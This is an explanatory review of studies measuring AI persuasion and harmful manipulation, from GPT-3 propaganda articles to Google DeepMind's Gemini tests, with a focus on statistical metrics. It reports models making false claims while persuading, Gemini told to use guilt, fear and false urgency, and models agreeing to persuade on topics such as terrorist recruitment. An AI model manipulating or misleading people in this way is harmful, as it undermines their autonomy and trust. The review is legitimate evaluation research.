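In the British experiments, the newer GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence, but only 62 percent of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Either way, people who talked with the more persuasive version heard more falsehoods,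 which the treatment effect does not measure.

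## Counting how many people agree: a propaganda study and a seven-model comparison

Someone running a propaganda campaign may care less about how far each reader's opinion moves than about how many readers end up believing its claims. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured persuasion by how many people agreed with a claim. It compared the share who agreed among Americans who had read an article promoting the claim with the share among those who had read nothing on the topic.

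The researchers took six short articles that journalists and other investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably linked to the Iranian or Russian state. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three articles on each topic. They gave it a sentence or two containing the original's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. They also summarised each original in a plain claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border.

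In December 2021, 8,221 people rated these claims on a five-point scale. Each person rated the claims for four randomly chosen topics without reading an article, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. The ratings without an article served as the control.

| Article | Share agreeing | Rise in points | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
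| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 30% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 25% |
| GPT-3, only articles that made the claim | 45.6% | 21.2 | 28% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 29% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 | 37% |

The persuasion rate is the rise in agreement divided by the 75.6 percent of people who would not have agreed anyway. All three measures rank the articles in the same order because they share a control group, but they differ in how close they put GPT-3 to the original. GPT-3 reached 92 percent of the original's level of agreement but only 83 percent of its effect. The first figure overstates how close GPT-3 came because it includes the roughly one quarter of people who would have agreed without reading anything.

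Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended claim, and removing them closed about half the gap. Giving GPT-3 clearer claims and better-written examples closed most of it. The last row is probably too high, because Goldstein and colleagues chose the best of three articles using the same answers they then reported. If each article had about 400 readers, picking the highest score from three equally good articles would add about two points by luck. A fair test would show the winning articles to new readers.

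How many people agree also depends heavily on the claim. *Generative propaganda* studied a state-backed website before and after it adopted AI tools. The site's topics had changed along with its tools, so a difference in agreement across all its articles could have come from claims that were easier to agree with rather than from better writing. The study therefore tested only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

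### One answer per claim

Goldstein and colleagues asked about each claim only once, so readers had no earlier answer to stick to. But the design still gave them some hint of the study's purpose, because they had already rated four similar claims before reading an article and could probably guess that another was coming.

The main drawback of asking each reader only once is that nobody can tell who changed their mind. Agreement rose by 23 points among readers of the original propaganda, so the articles must have won over at least 23 in every 100 readers. They could have won over as many as 47 if they also put off everyone who would otherwise have agreed. The articles therefore convinced between 30 and 63 percent of the readers who would not otherwise have agreed. The top of that range is implausible, but one answer per reader isn't enough to rule it out. Measuring each reader's starting attitude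 would narrow the range, although some people would still appear to switch sides just because their answers vary.

A single answer also doesn't show how firmly readers opposed the claim before reading the article. Another of the six claims was that sanctions on Iran and Russia had helped the US control European businesses. Most Americans had probably not considered this, and many may have had no view on it. The study counted "neither agree nor disagree" as not agreeing, so a neutral reader had to move only one step to be counted as agreeing.

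### Cutting a scale in two

When researchers reduce a five-point scale to "agrees" and "doesn't agree", they record only changes that cross the cutoff. The result depends on how many people start just below it. Suppose two audiences of 100 people each give these answers before hearing an argument.

| Answer | Undecided audience | Divided audience |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 10 | 20 |
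| Disagree (2) | 20 | 20 |
| Neither (3) | 40 | 10 |
| Agree (4) | 20 | 40 |
| Strongly agree (5) | 10 | 10 |

Both audiences average 3. The argument moves half of the people at each answer up one step, except for those already at the top, so both averages rise by 0.45. In the undecided audience, 20 neutral people come to agree, raising agreement from 30 to 50 percent. In the divided audience, only five do, raising it from 50 to 55 percent. The argument worked equally well on both audiences, but measuring the rise in agreement makes it look four times as effective on the undecided one.

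The comparison would change again if researchers counted neutral answers as agreement. Both audiences would then gain 10 points, because each has 20 people who start at "disagree".

Researchers accept these drawbacks because "20 percent more of the audience agrees" is easier to understand than "the average rose by 0.45". Choosing the cutoff before seeing the data prevents them from picking whichever one gives the best result. Reporting results on the full scale as well lets readers check whether the cutoff matters. Goldstein and colleagues also reported average ratings and found similar patterns.

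### Four chatbots and a campaign advertisement

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, also gives results for both the full scale and the two-way split. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models on two American policy proposals. The proposals were to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and to let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

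The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. The chatbots argued against the minimum wage increase and for the tuition policy. A typical conversation had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. People in the comparison condition watched an unrelated video, and another group watched a 43-second campaign advertisement for the tuition policy. The effects below are differences from the comparison condition, in percentage points for the two-way split and in scale points for the full scale.

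| Persuader | Tuition, two-way | Tuition, full scale | Wage, two-way | Wage, full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 0.635 | 15.9 | 0.579 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 0.560 | 14.1 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 0.567 | 11.7 | 0.518 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 0.512 | 12.7 | 0.460 |
| Advertisement | 13.5 | 0.414 | 5.9 | – |

On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was the weakest of the four models on the full scale but beat GPT-4.1 on the two-way split, 0.127 to 0.117 as proportions. This could happen if GPT-4.1 made more people a little less enthusiastic about the increase, while Grok 4 moved more people across the cut. But the 0.010 gap is within sampling error. Each figure has a standard error of 0.011, so the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.013 to 0.016. GPT-4.1's lead on the full scale isn't statistically significant either, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was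 more persuasive.

The cut affected the comparison between the two policies more clearly. The chatbots moved people by similar amounts on the full scale, 0.57 points on tuition and 0.52 on the minimum wage, but the two-way effect was 20.3 percentage points on tuition and only 13.6 on the minimum wage. Starting attitudes probably explain much of this difference. Participants initially averaged about 4.15 out of 5 on the minimum wage, well above the midpoint, and 2.83 on tuition, close to it. Someone who goes from strongly to mildly supporting a higher minimum wage has moved a full point without changing sides.

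Splitting the scale also discards information. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average effect was about 29 times its standard error on the full scale and 19 times after the split. An experiment that recorded only which side of the split each person was on would need roughly twice as many participants to measure its effect with the same relative precision.

All four chatbots were more persuasive than the tuition advertisement on both measures, but they had much more time, since a conversation could last up to 500 seconds. The result shows that one conversation persuades more than one short advertisement, but it doesn't show that chatbots persuade more per minute. A campaign can also show an advertisement many times, and to people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

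The advertisement figure for the minimum wage is less reliable. The researchers had planned to show some participants a video opposing the increase, but a technical fault left them with a blank page, so the researchers moved them to the comparison group. In place of the missing result, they used one from an earlier experiment, in which an advertisement had increased opposition by 9.7 percentage points. After they reweighted that experiment's participants to resemble the new sample, the figure fell to 5.9. The chatbots' average lead is therefore 3.9 points over the original figure but 7.7 over the adjusted one. The adjustment also halved the standard error, which is odd because reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

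### Arguing against what each person thinks

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This time the chatbots argued against whatever view the participant had given at the start. Since nobody could start out neutral, everyone who talked with a chatbot had room to move at least three of the scale's four points toward the chatbot's position. In the first experiment, someone who already strongly supported the tuition policy had no room to move.

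Grok 4 was in both experiments, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of what the new design changed. When its audience were all supporters, its effect against the minimum wage increase rose from 0.46 to 0.56 points on the full scale, but its two-way effect fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percentage points. Supporters have further to move than other people, but they also start further from the cut. Sampling error could explain either change, and the samples and prompts weren't identical.

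To get an overall score for each model, Chen, Kalla and Le combined its results for both policies and both directions of argument.

| Model | Two-way effect | Full-scale effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points | 0.563 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points | 0.518 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points | 0.410 |

Claude scores about 20 percent higher than GPT-5 on the two-way split but only 2 percent higher on the full scale. The models rank in the same order on both, but a reader who saw only the two-way results would think Claude was clearly ahead.

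The prompt matters more than the scale in this comparison. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used an instruction to rely on information, which had worked best in the British experiments. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 scored 20.4 percentage points and Claude 17.4. With the information prompt, Claude scored 20.3 and GPT-5 11.0. Claude comes first overall partly because the researchers gave each prompt equal weight. Someone trying to persuade people would use whichever prompt worked best with their model, and when each model is judged by its better prompt, the two were practically tied.

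Unlike the British researchers, Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall advantage for the information prompt. On the full scale, however, it did slightly better than the plain prompt on both policies in both experiments, averaged over the models. On the two-way split, it did slightly better on the minimum wage and worse on tuition. The differences are small, but splitting the scale in two may have hidden a modest benefit.

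### Larger effects in one direction

In the second experiment, all four models had larger two-way effects when they argued for a policy than against it. On the minimum wage, however, the full scale gives the opposite result. The figures below are simple averages over the four models.

| Policy and direction | Two-way effect | Full-scale effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition, toward support | 25 points | 0.73 |
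| Tuition, toward opposition | 7 points | 0.24 |
| Wage, toward support | 17 points | 0.43 |
| Wage, toward opposition | 13 points | 0.64 |

A likely explanation is that many supporters of the minimum wage increase began at "strongly agree", so they could move a long way and still support it. Opponents may have started nearer the middle. On this policy, each model's two-way advantage for arguments in favour is also within sampling error. There were few opponents of the increase, so their results were imprecise.

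Even on tuition, where both measures agree, something other than the models may explain the difference. Opponents of the policy heard arguments for it, while supporters heard arguments against it. Opponents may have held weaker views or known less about the subject. Arguments for the policy may also be better. Chen, Kalla and Le add that the conservatives who take surveys on Prolific may be unusual, and that the pattern may be specific to these two policies.

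Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers randomised whether people talked with a chatbot but not which side it argued. The estimates for opponents and supporters are each unbiased, but comparing them means comparing two different kinds of people as well as two kinds of argument.

### Choosing the side at random

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues did randomise the side in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). In their experiment, reported in a 2026 revision of the paper, 1,523 Americans each considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. The researchers had already measured the political leanings of 43 models using survey questions, and for each topic they picked some models that leaned conservative and some that leaned liberal.

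For each proposal, software randomly assigned the participant to a conservative-leaning model, a liberal-leaning model, a model that presented both sides, or no conversation. It also randomly instructed each leaning model either to argue for its side or just to stay on topic and behave naturally. The conversation lasted three minutes, and the participant then chose "support" or "oppose". Participants did not give their opinions beforehand.

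The main score measures movement "toward the advocated side". It compares how often people gave the conservative answer after exposure to a conservative-leaning model with how often they gave it after exposure to a liberal-leaning one. If the conservative answer is more common in the first group, the models have moved people toward their own positions. Like the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups in the American election experiment, this score combines persuasion in both directions. The researchers report it as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, and also give effects in percentage points.

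Models instructed to argue persuaded people in both directions, but the conservative ones had more influence. They roughly doubled the odds of a conservative answer (odds ratio 2.16), while the liberal ones raised the odds of a liberal answer by about half (1.54). By contrast, the liberal side did better in the two-way results on tuition and the minimum wage. Comparing the conservative and liberal models doesn't isolate argument quality either, because different models argued for each side. But the result is a good reason not to conclude that AI is generally better at persuading people toward liberal positions.

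Aldahoul and colleagues never measured starting attitudes, so the study's "baseline" checks don't adjust for them. The checks repeated the analysis using only people who had no conversation as the comparison group, then using only people who heard both sides. The overall odds ratio rose from 1.48 to 1.49 in one case and didn't change in the other. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the choice of comparison group, but it doesn't show whether the models persuaded opponents, undecided people or wavering supporters.

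Party membership is a rough substitute for people's starting attitudes. People moved less when the model argued against their own party's position, even though more of them presumably disagreed with the model at the start and so had room to change sides. The researchers had predicted no difference, their pilot study had found the opposite pattern, and the result wasn't statistically significant within either type of conversation. The result could also be partly due to allowing only two answers, which hides any softening that stops short of changing sides.

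The paper also lists the share of conversations that ended on the model's side, in effect a ranking by absolute agreement. Mistral's models are near the top with 69 percent and Anthropic's near the bottom with 40 percent, although Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. The popularity of each side probably explains much of this. On gun control, for example, the researchers used Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Phi as conservative-leaning models, and the companies behind all three are near the bottom of the list, while Mistral's model was on the liberal side. If more participants already held liberal views on the proposals, a liberal-leaning model would score well without changing anyone's mind.

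### Models without instructions to persuade

When the leaning models behaved naturally, they had no detectable effect. The odds ratio was 0.98, a change of −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio from 0.82 to 1.17. Before collecting the data, Aldahoul and colleagues set the smallest effect worth caring about at an odds ratio of 1.25 in each direction, or about 1.56 with the two directions combined. The interval excludes an effect that large. Its upper end would mean a shift of only about two percentage points in each direction if opinion were otherwise evenly split.

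Instructions to argue for a side added 10.6 percentage points. The study's headline figure, an average effect of 3.5 points across all the leaning models, would therefore have been higher for the same models if more conversations had included these instructions. If about a third included them, an effect of roughly 10 points in those conversations and zero in the rest would average about 3.5. The researchers assigned more people to the natural conversations, without instructions, because a small effect there would be harder to detect.

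Aldahoul and colleagues describe an effect of 3.5 points as at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. They compare it with earlier experiments in which advertisements changed people's choice of candidate by about 1 or 2 percentage points, but acknowledge that those studies measured a different outcome. The effect looks small next to the 13.5-point effect of the tuition advertisement, which people watched just before giving their opinion of the policy it promoted.

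The null result covers only movement toward the position each model had taken on survey questions. A model that leans liberal when it has to choose an answer may still explain both sides fairly in a conversation, and then there is little reason to expect participants to move to the left. Excluding the 391 conversations in which the participant never typed a message raised the odds ratio only to 1.02, so silent participants don't explain the lack of an effect.

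## Google DeepMind's manipulation tests: flipped beliefs, strengthened beliefs and odds ratios

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, scores opponents and supporters of a claim separately. A count of everyone who agrees with the claim after the experiment would include people who already agreed, which can hide how well the model persuades everyone else. The study consists of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

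Participants gave their starting attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they rated their preference between two invented supplements, such as a sleep tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy the next day and a slower one with few side effects.

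About a third of the participants in each domain then turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked with Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose the proposal. In the "explicit steering" condition, its instructions also included using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, its instructions prohibited deceiving the participant or making up information. Afterwards, everyone gave a second rating.

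### Sorting people by their first answer

A participant's starting attitude determines which of two measures applies. The flip measure applies to people who start on the other side of the midpoint from the persuader (Gemini or the cards), and they count as a success if they cross to the persuader's side. The strengthening measure applies to people who already lean the persuader's way or start at exactly 50. Strengthening means moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, which is a normalised gain of 0.5 or more.

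The table shows what this requires when the persuader argues for a policy.

| Starting attitude | Measure | Final answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Flip | Above 50 |
| 49 | Flip | Above 50 |
| 50 | Strengthening | 75 or higher |
| 60 | Strengthening | 80 or higher |
| 98 | Strengthening | 99 or higher |
| 100 | Strengthening | None available |

The flip rate excludes people who already agree, because they can't be won over and counting them would make a model look less persuasive when many participants start out as supporters. Splitting participants by their answers from before the conversation also preserves the benefit of random assignment, so regression to the mean should affect both randomly assigned groups equally.

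Both measures still reduce a 100-point scale to a yes or no. An opponent who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, but one who moves 39 points, from 10 to 49, does not.

The required movement also jumps at the midpoint. Someone who starts at 49 needs to move two points to count, but someone who starts at 50 needs to move 25. Neutral people are included in the strengthening group even though they have no belief to strengthen. If the persuader argued for each side equally often, people with an opinion should have split about evenly between the two measures, so the extra people in the strengthening group must have been neutral. They would then make up roughly a fifth of that group in policy and finance and a seventh in health.

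A one-point move from 98 to 99 counts as strengthening, but someone who starts at 100 can't strengthen at all, so the ceiling still lowers the measure of strengthened beliefs. Neither this measure nor the measure of flipped beliefs records persuasion in the wrong direction, since a supporter whom Gemini turns against the policy counts the same as a supporter who doesn't move.

The definition of a flip also varies slightly, since policy participants had to pass 50 but health participants only had to reach it. People torn between two supplements will often answer 50, so the looser health definition probably raised the flip rate there for both Gemini and the cards.

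### What an odds ratio measures

Akbulut and colleagues report how much better Gemini did than the cards as an odds ratio. The odds of a flip are the share of people who flip divided by the share who don't:

odds ratio = [AI share ÷ (1 − AI share)] ÷ [card share ÷ (1 − card share)]

A ratio of 1 means the AI and the cards did equally well. If 10 percent of opponents flip with the cards and 20 percent with the AI, the odds are 0.11 and 0.25, so the ratio is 2.25. If the shares are 50 and 60 percent, the difference is still ten percentage points, but the odds are 1 and 1.5, so the ratio is only 1.5.

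| Flip with the cards | Flip with the AI | Rise in points | Persuasion rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 11% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% | 1.50 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 25% | 2.67 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 | 14% | 1.56 |

The persuasion rate here uses the cards as the comparison condition. It ranks the first two rows in the opposite order from the odds ratio because 90 percent of people were still unpersuaded after the cards in one row and 50 percent in the other. In the last two rows, the AI flips the same share of people, but its odds ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.56 when the cards flip more people.

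An advantage of odds ratios is that the same ratio can describe an effect at any starting rate. No model can double a flip rate of 60 percent, but one that doubles the odds raises the rate to 75 percent. The results are also equivalent whether researchers count the people who flipped or the people who didn't, because switching from one to the other turns a ratio of 2 into a ratio of one half.

The disadvantage of odds ratios is that most readers think in percentages. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran short online debates in which 900 people faced either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds of higher agreement with its side after the debate were 81.2 percent greater than with a human debater. Readers can easily misread this as meaning that GPT-4 was 81 percent more persuasive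 or persuaded 81 percent more people.

If half of the people who debated a human agreed with their opponent afterward, the same increase in odds would mean that 64 percent of those who debated GPT-4 did. That is 14 points higher, or 29 percent more people. If 80 percent agreed after debating a human, the figure for GPT-4 would be 88 percent, only 8 points higher. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26 to 161 percent, so in the first case GPT-4's advantage could be between 6 and 22 points.

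Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a percentage. When GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, which is equivalent to odds of 1.81 (64.4 divided by 35.6). But this percentage leaves out ties, which are common on a five-point scale. If three in ten comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 45 percent of all comparisons and less persuasive in 25 percent.

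### Results for policy, finance and health

The table gives the results for Gemini with explicit steering. The shares come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Domain and measure | Cards | Gemini | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
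| Health, flipped | 46% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

Gemini beat the cards significantly on every measure except strengthening in health, where the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.32. Its advantage was largest in finance, where the share of people who strengthened their view rose from 17 to 49 percent. That is just under three times as many people, even though the odds ratio is 4.76.

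The finance results also show that the choice of metric can change which kind of persuasion a model seems better at. Gemini's advantage over the cards was larger for strengthening existing preferences than for flipping them when measured by odds ratio (4.76 versus 3.44), but smaller when measured by persuasion rate (39 versus 46 percent). The rises were almost the same size, 32 points for strengthening and 30 for flipping, but the persuasion rate divides each rise by the share of people the cards had left unmoved, which was smaller for flipping.

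With non-explicit steering, Gemini did nearly as well in policy, with odds ratios of 1.83 for flips and 1.39 for strengthening. In finance the ratios were 3.05 and 3.53. In health they were 0.79 and 0.73, though only the strengthening ratio differed significantly from 1. A ratio below 1 means that the change was less likely with Gemini than with the cards, not that Gemini weakened people's preferences. In the health strengthening group, half of the people strengthened their preferences after talking with Gemini, compared with 58 percent of those who read the cards.

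The health odds ratio depends heavily on the share of preferences that the cards strengthened. Explicitly steered Gemini strengthened 59 percent of preferences in health and 49 percent in finance, yet its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. If the health cards had strengthened only 17 percent, as the finance cards did, Gemini's 59 percent would have given an odds ratio of about 7.

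Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective and that this may partly explain Gemini's weak result. They suggest the presentation mattered. The health cards quoted reviews supposedly written by focus group members, such as one from a user who reported being asleep within 15 minutes, while the finance cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results.

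Gemini also seems to have been worse at discussing health. With non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge an average of 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy, and they found it more repetitive on health. It flipped 41 percent of opponents in health, 46 percent in policy and 62 percent in finance, and these shares don't depend on the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

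To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need another group that saw no arguments. People may also have found it easier to change their minds about an invented supplement, whether the arguments came from the cards or from Gemini. In that case both would have high success rates in health, and the odds ratio would be a poor measure of how persuasive either was.

The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests. But the researchers combined participants who talked with Gemini and those who read the cards before comparing countries, so these tests don't show that Gemini was more persuasive in one country than another. Indian participants may use the scale differently or respond differently to arguments of any kind, and they considered different policies.

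Participants could also act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment, which makes it harder to feign a change of mind for the researchers' benefit. Explicitly steered Gemini raised the odds of signing a petition on its side by 34 percent, with the share of participants who signed rising from 34 to 40 percent. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so someone whom Gemini failed to persuade couldn't sign one on its side.

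That rule means the petition result partly repeats the belief result. If everyone who started neutral or on the persuader's side finished there, 49 percent of the people who ended up on that side signed after the cards, and 52 percent signed after talking with explicitly steered Gemini. On this assumption, roughly two thirds of the increase in signatures came from more people ending up on Gemini's side, and the rest came from those people being more willing to sign.

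The finance task is harder to interpret. Participants could invest a real bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and 62 percent did so after talking with explicitly steered Gemini, compared with 52 percent after the cards. These figures include people who rejected Gemini's advice and invested in their own strategy, so they measure confidence in a decision more than agreement with Gemini.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

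Google uses results like these in its safety framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably add to harm on a severe scale.

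The April 2026 version of Google's framework defines added harm relative to a world without generative AI. Comparing Gemini with cards fits that definition, but the result depends on which cards are used. If Google set an alert threshold at an odds ratio of 2, a model that flipped 40 percent of opponents would exceed it if the cards flipped 20 percent, but not if they flipped 30 percent. A manipulator without AI might use salespeople or a professional advertising campaign, which could be more or less persuasive than the cards.

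Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 saw the cards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but was not significantly more effective than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level and was not near the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

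Outsiders can't check how close the model came to the manipulation alert threshold, because the report doesn't give the threshold as a number. Under the 2026 framework, alert thresholds may rest on expert judgement as well as test results. When a model reaches one, Google assesses the model more closely. It may then update the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks are acceptable.

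FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, criticised Google's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out that the odds of belief change roughly doubled on average from the older model to the newer one. They argue that Gemini 3 Pro was probably more persuasive, but that Google tested too few people to establish it.

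The point about sample size is sound, because splitting people by starting attitude leaves only about half of them for each measure. If each model talked with about 210 people, its flip rate would come from roughly 105 of them. With an observed rate of 40 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 31 to 49 percent. The odds at the top of that range are more than twice the odds at the bottom, even before allowing for uncertainty about the cards.

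The estimates suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive, but they are so imprecise that they could easily differ by a factor of two by chance. The later study with 10,101 participants doesn't settle the question because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual increase in the odds of a flip. Suppose every new model multiplies those odds by 1.3. A small experiment would usually find no significant difference between one model and the next, but after four generations the odds would be almost three times as high. Comparing every model with the same cards, or with the same old model, would reveal the trend.

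The published odds ratios are for a model that Google has since replaced. Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Later that month, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced an even stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies another reason to run these tests. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they should assess in their most capable models. Companies that sign the code agree to evaluate their models, define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't prescribe a formula for measuring manipulation, so one company could report odds ratios and another the average number of points moved.

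Akbulut and colleagues note that both the code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small decisions, such as whether to donate up to three dollars to an invented campaign group. Researchers don't know how well such decisions predict behaviour when someone's savings or health are at stake.

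### Counting attempts

A laboratory can avoid the problem of headroom by measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency, and appeals to guilt or fear. The checking model flagged at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies with explicit steering and 8.8 percent with non-explicit steering.

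Explicitly steered Gemini used these tactics more than three times as often as non-explicitly steered Gemini, but it flipped only slightly more opponents in the policy tests (49 percent compared with 46 percent), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A company would therefore see a large difference in risk between the two sets of instructions if it measured only attempts, but little difference if it measured only changed minds.

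People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting, in which case those appeals didn't cause the failure to persuade.

Even a count of manipulation attempts depends partly on the audience. With explicit steering, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its replies when a language model played the participant, more than twice as often as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the difference probably arose because simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

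The count also depends on who decides what is manipulative. The language model that did the counting was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57 percent of the time on borderline ones. People often disagree about borderline cases too. For example, a warning that a policy will endanger children could be a fair argument or an appeal to fear.

FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation measures something simpler, whether a model will try to persuade someone at all when told to, on topics ranging from trivial matters of taste to terrorist recruitment. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those on clearly harmful topics. On those topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied less than 10 percent of the time.

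Gemini's score depended heavily on the settings. On the clearly harmful topics, it made an attempt about 90 percent of the time when set to reason briefly before answering, and about 25 percent when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to try its hardest, reduced the rate to 75 percent.

This evaluation needs no human participants, so it can cover topics on which trying to change people's minds would be unethical. Starting attitudes and scale limits can't distort its scores, but the scores can still hit a ceiling. In FAR.AI's August 2025 tests, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial political topics and conspiracy theories, so their scores on those topics were nearly the same. The models may still have differed greatly in how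 many people they would have convinced.

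## OpenAI's comparisons with human writers

In December 2024, OpenAI tested whether its models could write more persuasive arguments than people do. Evaluators rated how persuasive the human and model arguments were, rather than whether the arguments had changed their own minds. OpenAI reported how often a model's argument got the higher rating.

OpenAI (2024) published the results in o1's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. It rated o1's persuasion risk "medium" on the scale it used at the time, which ran from low to critical. It described o1's arguments as similarly persuasive to human ones. That description is modest, because o1 beat a randomly chosen human argument at least 80% of the time, whereas an equally persuasive writer would win 50% of the time.

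### The ChangeMyView test

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta".

OpenAI collected posts from the forum and persuasive replies that people had written, then had its models reply to the same posts. Evaluators read a post and a reply by a person or a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings. A model's score is the probability that a random reply from the model was rated higher than a random human reply.

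GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini all scored roughly 80 to 90 percent. OpenAI treated these scores as percentiles among human writers and said that clearly superhuman performance would mean passing the 95th percentile.

A delta records that the poster's own view changed, but the evaluators weren't the posters. Someone who has always worn shoes indoors may give top marks to a defence of the habit even though they already agreed with it. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention asking evaluators for their own opinions, so nobody can adjust the scores for their starting attitudes. If similar evaluators rated the human and AI replies, those attitudes shouldn't favour either side, but they would still add noise.

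### Why scores bunch together near the top

The probability of outranking a human shows how often a model wins, but not by how much. If ratings of human and AI replies follow bell curves with the same spread, the two are related as follows:

probability of outranking a human = Φ(gap ÷ √2)

The gap is the difference between the average ratings, in standard deviations. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The √2 is there because both replies in a comparison vary.

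| Chance of outranking a human reply | Gap in standard deviations | Human replies that the model's typical reply beats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 88% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 96% |
| 95% | 2.3 | 99% |
| 99% | 3.3 | 99.9% |

Going from 90 to 95 percent takes about three times as much improvement as going from 50 to 55 percent. A model already near the top can therefore get much better while its score hardly changes. This ceiling effect comes from the formula and would occur even if the rating scale had no upper limit.

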